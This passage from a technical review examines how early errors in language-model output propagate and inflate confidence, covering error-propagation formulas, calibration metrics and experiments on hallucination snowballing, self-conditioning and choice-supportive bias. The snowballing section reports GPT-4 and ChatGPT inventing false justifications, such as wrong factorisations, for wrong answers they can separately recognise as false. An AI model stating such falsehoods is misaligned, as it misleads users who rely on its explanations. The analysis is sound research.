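a − p(i) = (a − b) × (1 − p(i − 1))

The first factor measures how much an error in the previous token affects the current one, and the second is the chance that the previous token was wrong. Raw probabilities are therefore safe to use only if the earlier text is almost certainly right or the current token is just as likely to be right after a mistake. For the second token in the example, the overstatement is 0.93 × 0.6, or about 0.56.

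### The long run and the effect of recovery

Over many steps, p(i) settles at a value that no longer changes. Setting p(i) and p(i − 1) to the same number p* gives p* = a p* + b(1 − p*), and therefore

p* = b / (1 − a + b)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.02, p* is 0.02 / 0.07, or about 0.29. Each step multiplies the distance from p* by a − b, which is 0.93 here, so the distance takes nearly ten tokens to halve.

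The formula for p* doesn't include the starting value. Unconditional confidence in an answer whose first token was certainly right would also fall to 0.29, because each later token has a 5% chance of introducing a new error and the model seldom recovers. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 isolates the inherited doubt. Every token after the first then has a raw probability of 1, but the unconditional confidence stays at 0.4.

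The result depends heavily on b. The next table keeps a at 0.95 and the first token at 0.4:

| b | Fourth token | Average over four tokens | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

If a model recovers from one wrong token in five, the long-run value is already 0.80. In the last row b equals a, so an earlier mistake makes no difference and the unconditional confidence matches the raw probabilities. How serious the problem is in practice therefore depends mostly on how often models recover, which can't be determined from the formula.

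The same equation describes some real behaviour well. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that answer a question and then revise their answer over several rounds. Here a is the chance that a right answer stays right after a round, and b is the chance that the model corrects a wrong one. The researchers estimated both from a single round, and the accuracy they predicted over five rounds closely followed the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. When they set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, the accuracy always converged to the same final level, as the formula for p* implies.

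The equation suits self-correction unusually well because the model saw only its latest answer in each round, so nothing older could influence the result. *MarkovScale* (2026) also models repeated answers as moves between right and wrong, and calls this a "deliberate coarse-grained abstraction". A model writing a single answer conditions on all its earlier tokens, so the good fit for self-correction is little evidence that the equation works token by token.

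### Confidence after a reasoning chain

When a model reasons before answering, the text that may hide an error is the reasoning chain. Li and colleagues define the model's confidence in an answer as a sum over every chain it could have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | chain, question) × P(chain | question)

The model's confidence in an answer is conditional on the chain of reasoning it wrote and doesn't account for how likely it was to write that chain. Suppose a model solving a mathematics problem has a 50% chance of writing a chain that leads to 12, a 30% chance of one that leads to 15 and a 20% chance of one that leads to 18. It answers 12 with a probability of 0.99 after the first chain and 0.01 after either of the others. If it writes the first chain, its confidence in 12 is 0.99, but its probability of answering 12 across all three chains is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2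 × 0.01 = 0.50.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ chains of 100 tokens, and real chains are often longer. Li and colleagues approximate the sum by varying a few important tokens.

This sum and the equation for p(i) both use the law of total probability, but the equation averages over whether the earlier text is true, while the sum averages over what the earlier text might have been. The sum removes the confidence that comes from having committed to one chain, but if a model makes the same mistake in every chain, the sum will be close to 1 and the answer will still be wrong.

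Li and colleagues' measurements show how uninformative the reported probability can be. They tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and selected the answers so that half were right. On school-level mathematics, the probability of the answer given its reasoning chain had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 48.4%, close to the 50% that would result from giving every answer a score of 1. The ECE was 43.7% on harder mathematics and 38.1% on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

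Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, traced how this confidence builds up in models that handle both images and text. They measured the probability of a model's final answer before any reasoning and at successive points along the chain. For Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems, the probability rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of sequence probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. A version of the model trained to reason had an accuracy of 80.3% but a PRR of only 0.011, which means that using sequence probability to choose which answers to reject worked about as well as choosing at random.

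To test whether the model's own text caused this, Welch and colleagues hid every exact mention of the final answer in the reasoning chain and recomputed the answer's probability. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy could not change. On 3,900 questions about images that require outside knowledge, the PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model reached without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is strong evidence that the model's probability for its answer depended partly on the answer already appearing in its reasoning.

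The effect was weaker on the mathematics problems, where hiding the answer raised the PRR from 0.115 to 0.200, still far below the 0.522 without reasoning. Hiding random tokens instead lowered it to −0.032. A reasoning chain can imply an answer without stating it, and the hidden numbers may also have been needed for the calculation.

In a smaller test with 200 problems, the researchers asked the model to reason and answer again several times, with all its earlier attempts in its context. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, but its accuracy did not improve to match.

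### Why multiplying all the probabilities is no remedy

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens at least still reflects the doubt about the first one, because later factors can't raise the product above 0.4. In the four-token example, the product is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.34, close to the unconditional confidence of 0.38 for the last token.

In longer answers, the product no longer resembles the unconditional confidence. The product equals p(i) when b is 0, so using it amounts to assuming that every error is permanent. After 100 tokens, the product is 0.0025, while the unconditional confidence with b = 0.02 is still 0.29.

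The product is also the same wherever the doubtful token occurs. If the 0.4 belongs to the last of the four tokens instead of the first, the product is still 0.34 and the average raw probability is still 0.81. But the average unconditional confidence rises from 0.39 to 0.77, because the other three tokens now come before the doubtful one and an error in it can't affect them. The rest of the answer is much more trustworthy when the doubtful token comes last, and neither the product nor the average raw probability reflects this.

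For reasoning chains, the product replaces extreme overconfidence with extreme underconfidence. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the probability of the whole response had an ECE of 50.0% on both sets of mathematics problems, because almost all answers received a confidence near 0 although half were right.

The product ranked the mathematics answers better than the probability of the final answer alone, with an AUROC of 66.7% against 60.7% on the school-level problems and 79.0% against 73.9% on the harder ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to length, since wrong responses tended to be longer and the product shrinks as a response gets longer. On the mixed reasoning tasks, where right and wrong responses were more similar in length, the product had the lower AUROC, at 63.6% against 66.1%.

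*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports a related problem with methods that discard reasoning chains containing stretches of low token confidence. On the chains it examined, much of what these methods detected was length. A method that mainly penalises length may discard a correct long answer to a hard question, or keep a wrong answer because the model made its mistake early and stopped soon afterwards.

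### What a model's output is conditional on

The equation for p(i) treats the model's output as the value of a, the chance of being right given that the earlier text is right. But the model computes the probability of the next token given the actual prefix, even when that prefix is false, as it is after "Spanish". Vazhentsev and colleagues present the equation as a simplified example and state that its assumptions do not hold in real language models.

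The model's output can still come close to a when its training text was written by people who knew their subject. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

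When this model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts a prize with probability 1, although the right probability is 1/2. An expert's choice would reveal where the prize is, but the model's random choice does not. With p(1) = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0, the equation gives the right value, p(2) = 0.5, while the model outputs a, which is 1.

Ortega and colleagues correct the prediction by treating the model's own choice as an intervention, which means ignoring what the choice would have revealed about the expert's knowledge. The model then averages over both possible locations of the prize and predicts a 1/2 probability of finding it. This correction requires knowing that the expert's choice depended on the location, which the records of choices and results alone do not show.

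Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, apply the argument to language models. Their example is a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the prefix, and the model may continue as if a knowledgeable writer had supplied the name. They argue that a larger model trained on more of the same data would still have this problem, because it comes from the structure of the training data.

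Douglas and colleagues expect further training on a model's own outputs to reduce the problem, because the model then learns what follows from its own choices. They proved this for a simplified decision problem and demonstrated it with models trained on simple games. If such training works in chatbots, their token probabilities may already include some doubt about earlier text, and a correction that assumes they equal *a* would count that doubt twice. But post-trained models place extra confidence in their own output, which suggests that the training doesn't remove the effect entirely.

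### Where the token-by-token model fails

Real models also depend on more than the last token. To support their simplification, Vazhentsev and colleagues reported in 2024 that Gemma 7b gave the preceding token the largest attention weight in 76% of cases. This is weak support because attention weights are biased towards recent tokens. In the "Spanish" example, the closing words about official languages are many tokens away from the word that makes them false. In the researchers' later experiments, their method usually worked better with information from ten earlier tokens than from one or two, which also suggests that more distant tokens matter.

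Many tokens, such as "is" and "the", make no claim that could be true or false. Ideally they would leave the existing confidence unchanged, as if a were 1 and b were 0. If the equation uses their raw probabilities instead, it treats ordinary variation in wording as a risk of error, which brings back the bias against long answers. For example, with a = 0.99 and no recovery, twenty such words would lower a confidence of 0.80 to 0.65.

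Larger units avoid some of this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies a similar model to whole reasoning steps, which can more sensibly be right or wrong. One of its examples has 12 steps and a 3% error rate per step. Without recovery, the chance that all 12 are right would be 0.97¹², or about 69%. The paper acknowledges that this, too, is a modelling assumption, because transformers use the full context, not only the latest step.

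A single value of b for a whole answer is also unrealistic. Suppose a biography gives the wrong year of birth and then uses it to calculate the person's age at death. The age will almost certainly be wrong, so b is near 0. If the next sentence states that Paris is the capital of France, the wrong year does not affect whether that is true, so b equals a. Lowering the model's confidence in both claims because the year is doubtful would make its confidence more accurate for the age but too low for the claim about Paris. A useful correction therefore has to estimate which later claims depend on the doubtful one.

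## Experiments on early mistakes that lead to later ones

An early mistake may cause further mistakes. It may also raise the token probabilities or stated confidence of those later mistakes, or make the model keep giving its first answer. These are separate claims, although discussions often merge them. A model could keep making errors while its token probabilities fell, or keep giving a wrong answer without adding new false statements. If errors become more common after a mistake, the model becomes more overconfident even if its confidence stays level. Most experiments have tested only whether errors cause more errors.

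### False explanations for wrong answers

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known experiments in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the second about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the models had to say whether a series of flights connected two of the cities.

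Both models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time and then explained the answer. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked in a fresh session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 rejected the claim. They use the term snowballing for cases where a model makes a false claim that fits its earlier mistake, although it can identify the claim as false when asked separately. To measure how often this happened, they extracted the false claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session.

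| Model and questions | Wrong answers out of 500 | False claims recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, flights | 410 (82.0%) | 396 (96.6%) |
| ChatGPT, primes | 339 (67.8%) | 125 (36.9%) |
| ChatGPT, senators | 153 (30.6%) | 98 (64.1%) |
| GPT-4, flights | 442 (88.4%) | 417 (94.3%) |
| GPT-4, primes | 374 (74.8%) | 346 (92.5%) |
| GPT-4, senators | 435 (87.0%) | 323 (74.3%) |

Averaged over the three question sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The ChatGPT average should be 66%, because Zhang and colleagues give 98 out of 153 as 68.6% when it is 64.1%. The variation between question sets matters more than this error, since ChatGPT recognised nearly all its invented flights but little more than a third of its false factors.

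These results show that ignorance alone does not explain the false claims. They are weaker evidence that the first answer caused the false claims, because the researchers never changed that answer while keeping everything else the same. The questions also leave a model few options after a wrong answer. If it has denied that a prime number is prime, it can only admit the mistake, avoid naming factors or write something false, because no true factorisation exists. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit its mistake in only a few cases.

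The correct answer was also the same for every question in a set, "Yes" for the primes and "No" for the senators and flights. The researchers chose this design so that each wrong answer would come with a specific claim they could check. But a model inclined to answer "No" to questions about primes would do badly whatever it knew. GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time on average, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests a strong inclination of this kind. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how common snowballing is in ordinary use. The recognition rates have a similar weakness, since they count only false claims, and a model that rejected true claims just as readily would also score well.

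Asking the models to think step by step before answering prevented most of the errors. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-4's from 83.4% to 3.9%. The models still recognised most of the false claims in the remaining errors. ChatGPT recognised 123 of 141, and GPT-4 recognised 55 of 58 (about 95%), though the GPT-4 sample is small. When a mistake did occur in the reasoning, later steps often still built on it.

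Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, had almost no effect. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.9, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 81.7% and its recognition rate fell from 87.0% to 84.9%. ChatGPT's figures changed by less than two percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues had no access to the models' token probabilities, so their experiments can't show whether the models gave the false explanations high probabilities. The experiments provide evidence about further errors and, less directly, about the tendency to stick to an answer.

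### Errors in the context

Mistakes accumulate in a long task even if none of them influences another. An experiment that tests whether errors cause later errors therefore has to measure whether earlier mistakes lower the accuracy of individual later steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with simple addition. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its value to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the total should be 50 but the model has written 40, and the next word is worth 7, 47 counts as correct. Unlike the questions about primes, this task allows a model to be right after a mistake.

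Sinha and colleagues then replaced the conversation history with an artificial one in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They found it in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and in three models with more than 200 billion: Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

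A long text can lower accuracy regardless of its content, so the histories without errors are an important control. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the largest were almost perfect, so the largest models' decline with error-filled histories came from the errors themselves. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that mistakes in the context cause more mistakes. But there were many errors spread over 99 turns, so the result doesn't show how much damage a single early one does. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and they measured only accuracy.

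Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that the software may have helped by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the available context and introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when a task does not depend on older information.

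Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for instance because an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These are rough estimates based on written descriptions of the failures, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

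Similar patterns appear within a single reasoning chain. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that once open-weight models that handle images and text make their first error, all the remaining steps are wrong in 65% of cases. This figure doesn't show that the first error made the models reason worse, because a hard problem produces errors at many points, and any step that uses a wrong number will usually be wrong even if the reasoning from there is perfect.

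Deliberately altering a model's reasoning gives better evidence, and shows that errors often do not spread. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined 21,238 continuations of altered reasoning chains. The models carried the error forward in 27.8% of them, corrected it in 26.9% and bypassed it without comment in 45.3%. These shares varied widely by task. On school-level mathematics, the models bypassed the error in 94.5% of cases. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they carried it forward in 40.9% on average, ranging from 16.2% on one task to 96.8% on questions about geometric shapes. Errors spread more on tasks that were harder for the model.

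A late error can do more damage than an early one. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted mistakes into solutions that Qwen2.5-7B then had to complete. A wrong number in the second step cut accuracy by 14.64%, while one in the last of four steps cut it by 51.69%. The paper attributes this to models becoming more committed to their reasoning as they approach the answer. The reason may be simpler, since a mistake in the last step leaves almost no text in which to correct it. Under either explanation, the damage does not always grow with the amount of text after the error.

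### Seeing the first answer again

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured both confidence and the tendency to stick to an answer, whereas none of the experiments on errors in the context measured confidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked for a final answer, either leaving the model's first answer visible or replacing it with "xx". The model keeps no other memory of its answer, so hiding the text completely removes the answer's influence, which would be impossible with human participants.

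The second prompt could also contain advice that supposedly came from another language model with a known accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The full experiment used 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of these conditions. The researchers calculated confidence from the temperature-scaled logits of the two answer letters.

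Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human decisions.

To judge how much confidence was justified, they compared the model with an ideal observer that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose the observer is 80% sure of an answer and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The observer's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. If the advice is blank, the observer's confidence should not change. The table shows how far Gemma's average confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal observer's.

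| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

With blank advice, confidence was almost exactly right when the model's answer was hidden and 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. Only the answer's visibility differed, which is strong evidence that a model's own words can raise its token probability for an answer. But when the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. When the answer was visible, this overreaction and the added confidence partly cancelled out.

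The added confidence was similar in Gemma 3 27B (0.20) and somewhat smaller in OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.14). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer 42.6% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% of the time when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues could not measure o1-preview's confidence, because OpenAI did not provide its logits.

Further tests on Gemma narrowed down the cause. In one, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, and the bias disappeared. Gemma switched 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This fits the earlier finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output. In another test, the prompt supplied the latitudes of invented cities, and the bias remained, so the cause was not simply that Gemma relied on text in the prompt over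 facts from its training.

In the remaining test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and its first answer was always replaced with the wrong one. Gemma changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own visible answers, so it wasn't merely copying the answer attributed to it. This result also means the model usually abandons a mistake it can easily detect.

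Kumaran and colleagues show that seeing an answer raises confidence in it without any new evidence, which makes calibration worse. Their main experiment was not specifically about mistakes. Gemma's first answers were right about three-quarters of the time, and they do not report the added confidence separately for right and wrong ones. They do not show that wrong answers gain more confidence than right ones, or that a wrong answer leads to further false claims.

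Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the size of the bias varied greatly with how researchers constructed the prompt, and that the bias may be weaker in larger models.

### False text from another source

A model can also make a mistake because someone else put a false statement in its context. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, AAAI 2026) compared models' answers to the same questions with no extra text, with a correct passage and with a false one. It used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, both of which include supporting passages, and an OpenAI model rewrote the passages to contain plausible errors. Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered every question 15 times under each condition.

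Correct passages made the models more accurate, and false ones led to consistently wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues then examined questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without help but mostly got wrong after reading a false passage. In all three models, the uncertainty scores of the wrong answers clustered at low values, most strongly in Gemma, even though the passages contradicted what the models would otherwise say.

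They computed the uncertainty of each token from its K largest logits:

U = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

Here aₖ is the k-th largest logit, so large logits mean low uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the president of the United States. Without extra text, the five listed logits for the first token are 30.62, 25.87, 25.75, 20.35 and 4.56, which gives U = 5 / 112.15, or 0.045. After a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the largest logit rose to 45.28 and U fell to 0.033. When softmax is applied to the listed logits, the probability of the leading token also rises, from 0.98 to more than 0.999.

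The formula can give misleading results, however, because adding 10 to every logit lowers U without changing any of the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the average for the most certain tokens in each answer, which may hide doubt about the one word that matters.

In this experiment, false context led these models to make confident errors. The result is weaker evidence about how models respond to their own mistakes. A person who supplies a passage usually wants the model to use it, so agreeing with the passage can be the expected behaviour. The false text also stated the wrong answer or something close to it, whereas an early mistake in a long answer may be only loosely related to later claims.

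### Longer reasoning and repeated turns

If a model's own text raises its confidence, writing more text might raise it further. Two small studies from 2026 tested this on stated confidence, and neither found a consistent increase in overconfidence.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked language models 47 trick questions with four levels of reasoning, from none to a long solution with self-checking. They argue that a model settles on a hypothesis early, and that further reasoning then raises its confidence but not its chance of being right. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that answered at every level, accuracy rose from 46.1% without reasoning to 73.9% with the most, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. The model was very overconfident at every level, but most so without reasoning. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 percentage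 points without reasoning and by 25 with the most.

Hiremath and Hiremath base their claim of a drift on the expected calibration error (ECE), which rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with brief reasoning, then fell to 0.015 with the most reasoning. These values and the confidence gaps can't both be right. ECE averages the absolute gap in each bin, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and mean accuracy, which was 0.245 with the most reasoning.

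Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence value, and this sample may be biased because a model may be less likely to state a number when it is unsure. The larger Llama-3.3-70B answered only without reasoning, so its results provide no evidence about drift. Welch and colleagues found that the token probability of the final answer rose during reasoning whether or not the answer was right, which is much better evidence that a model's own text can inflate its confidence.

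Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, studied five-turn conversations. After the model's first answer, he used neutral prompts to ask it to elaborate, explain its reasoning or add anything important. He had prepared 150 questions but, because of the cost, used only 15 per model in these conversations, five from each of three categories. He had predicted that confidence would rise.

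| Model | Change in confidence, all questions | Change, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | −0.094 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | +0.004 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | +0.026 |

Only the change for Claude was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. On factual questions, none of the models' confidence changed, perhaps because it was already close to 100%.

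Harshavardhan also reports large changes in ECE, but these look like a measurement problem. As a control, he asked each question five times in separate sessions. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 in the first session to 0.005 in the second, even though nothing carried over between sessions. In the conversations, GPT-5.2's ECE jumped from 0.059 at the fourth turn to 0.629 at the fifth. The largest swings came from open-ended questions without a single correct answer, for which accuracy is hard to define.

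Both studies tested whether more text makes a model more confident in general, without starting from a known mistake. Their samples were so small that they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing partly to how models learn. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in text written by someone else, but in use it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike those in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Training text is also mostly self-consistent. An author who denies that a number is prime usually goes on to give its factors, so a model trained on such text will tend to give factors after the same denial.

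Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A conversation full of wrong sums is also a set of examples, and a model that is good at continuing patterns may continue the pattern of errors. This would explain why the larger models were also affected.

Another proposed cause is that the model answers before reasoning. When the first token is "Yes" or "No", the rest of the text has to fit an answer given without any intermediate steps. The large improvement from step-by-step prompting supports this explanation, but the explanation accounts mainly for the initial wrong answer and not for why the model keeps justifying it instead of correcting it.

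Some questions may also require more consecutive steps than a transformer can carry out while producing one token, because each token gets only one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal implies that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no such network can solve every case of the prime-number or flight problem in a single pass. Writing out the reasoning avoids this limit because each new token allows another pass.

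This argument explains less of the 2023 results than it might seem to. As Zhang and colleagues note, the limit applies only to sufficiently large problems, and it does not establish that 12 flights are too many. The argument also doesn't cover the senator questions, and GPT-4 got 87% of those wrong. A model that could not work out the answer and guessed evenly would be right about half the time. GPT-4 did much worse, so it must have favoured the wrong first word for some other reason.

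Kumaran and colleagues propose that a model's confidence in its visible first answer comes from a drive for self-consistency, in which the model treats its own choice as a sign that good evidence supported it. In support of this, the bias disappeared when the answer came from another model. But the bias could have the same cause as snowballing. People usually defend their own statements more than a stranger's, so a model could learn the same habit from ordinary text. Post-training could also produce the bias by rewarding answers that sound consistent and sure. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help separate these explanations, but Kumaran and colleagues tested only post-trained models.

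## When an error raises uncertainty or is corrected

An early mistake can make a model less confident in what follows by leading to text unlike anything in the training data, where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The model may also correct the mistake a few sentences later.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias, the mismatch between a model's training text and its own output, can grow as an answer gets longer. If a model writes a word that a person would rarely choose, the prefix resembles little in the training data. The next prediction is then less reliable, which makes another unusual word more likely. Errors can build up even if the model's accuracy on each token is very high.

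The earlier snowballing experiments fit this account, but exposure bias does not imply that confidence will rise. An unfamiliar prefix could just as well make the model less certain.

### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured how uncertainty changes over a long text. They compare two averages:

H = average of −log p over tokens the model writes itself (its entropy)

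L = average of −log p over tokens that people wrote (its log loss)

A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy per token on its own text (H) equals its average log loss per token on human text (L). For example, if H is 3.0 nats and L is 2.5, the calibration error is 0.5. An H of 3.0 is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens at each step, and an L of 2.5 to choosing among about 12. Text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. Neither average depends on whether the text is true, so an entropy-calibrated model can still make false claims.

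A 2020 theorem by Mark Braverman and colleagues limits the gap between a model's entropy and its log loss. If the model's distribution differs from the true one by ε, measured by KL divergence, the gap at step t is at most ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.11 at the first token and 1.01 at the hundredth.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each. Log loss on the human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, but the entropy of the models' own text rose, so on average these models became less certain as they wrote more.

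Larger models were hardly better calibrated on ordinary text. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, calibration error scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for articles and stories and −0.35 for code. At those rates, a tenfold reduction in error would take a model about 50 million times larger for text and 700 times larger for code. In the older families, the error on text barely changed with size.

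A simplified theory may explain the difference. Suppose a model derails whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training, and that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/iˢ. After m training tokens, the chance of writing such a rare token is proportional to m^(1/s − 1). If s is 1, the exponent is 0 and more data does not help, because new rare tokens keep appearing. For the programming solutions, s was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. For the Wikipedia articles s was 0.92, and for the stories it was 1.11, which correctly predicts little improvement. Three datasets are too few to confirm the theory.

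Users seldom see this drift because chatbots do not sample from a raw base model. Lowering the sampling temperature and training a model to follow instructions both reduce entropy, and in the largest instruction-tuned models it was too low. Both changes also increased the log loss, which means the models covered less of the variety in human writing.

Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle avoid this trade-off. Their method adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the model chose it:

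new p(token) ∝ exp[(1 + w) × log p(token) − w × F(token)]

F is the expected total entropy of everything after that token, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and F is 10 for the first and 12 for the second. With w = 0.5, their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The procedure starts at the last step, chooses the w that minimises log loss there, trains predictors of F and then moves back one step. If the predictors are accurate enough, entropy ends up close to log loss, and log loss is no higher than before.

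The method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of 1,024 tokens would require more than 100 million predictors. The method would also make the text more stable without showing which of its claims are false.

### How average uncertainty and confident errors fit together

A model can confidently continue a false claim even when entropy rises, because the entropy is an average over all tokens. Suppose that in a passage of 100 tokens, entropy rises from 2.5 to 3.0 for 95 tokens and falls from 2.5 to 0.05 for the five that elaborate on a false claim. The average still rises from 2.5 to 2.85.

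The type of error probably matters too. A plausible error such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" probably keeps later uncertainty low, because it is a fluent sentence of a very common kind that a model can easily continue. A garbled or very rare word probably raises uncertainty, because it gives the model little basis for predicting what follows. This is a conjecture, since Cao and colleagues did not check which passages were false.

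The drift also makes raw entropy a poor error detector in long texts from base models. Later tokens have higher entropy on average whether or not they are wrong, so a fixed cut-off would flag too many of them.

### TokUR and uncertainty at the point of error

*TokUR* looks for doubt at individual tokens. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, make small random changes to a model's weights and measure how much its predictions change. For each matrix W₀ that produces the queries or keys in the attention layers, they compute

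W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

U′ contains the eight directions in which the matrix has its largest effect, and ε contains random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. The original model writes the answer, and two altered copies then compute probabilities for each token.

The entropy of the copies' averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if the weights were known exactly. The difference is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the copies disagree. If one of two copies gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the total is about 0.69, of which about 0.33 is aleatoric and 0.37 epistemic. If both copies give 0.5 and 0.5, the total is the same, but all of it is aleatoric.

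In one example, Oula makes 96 deliveries at $100 each, Tona makes three-quarters as many, and the task is to find the difference in their pay. The correct calculation is 9,600 − 7,200 = 2,400, but Llama-3.2-1B wrote 7,200 − 9,600, and its uncertainty spiked at the reversed subtraction. In this case, uncertainty was also high later, at the minus sign in the final answer, which resulted from the error. In another example, the model failed to add seven years to someone's age and wrote 45 instead of 52, again with high uncertainty at the wrong number. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations.

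*TokUR* also tested the same model on 5,500 mathematics questions at 11 levels of difficulty. Wrong solutions had higher uncertainty than right ones at every level, although the two became harder to tell apart on difficult questions. The next table gives AUROC, in percent, for the model on three other sets of mathematics problems. *TokUR* normally adds up the uncertainty of all tokens in a solution.

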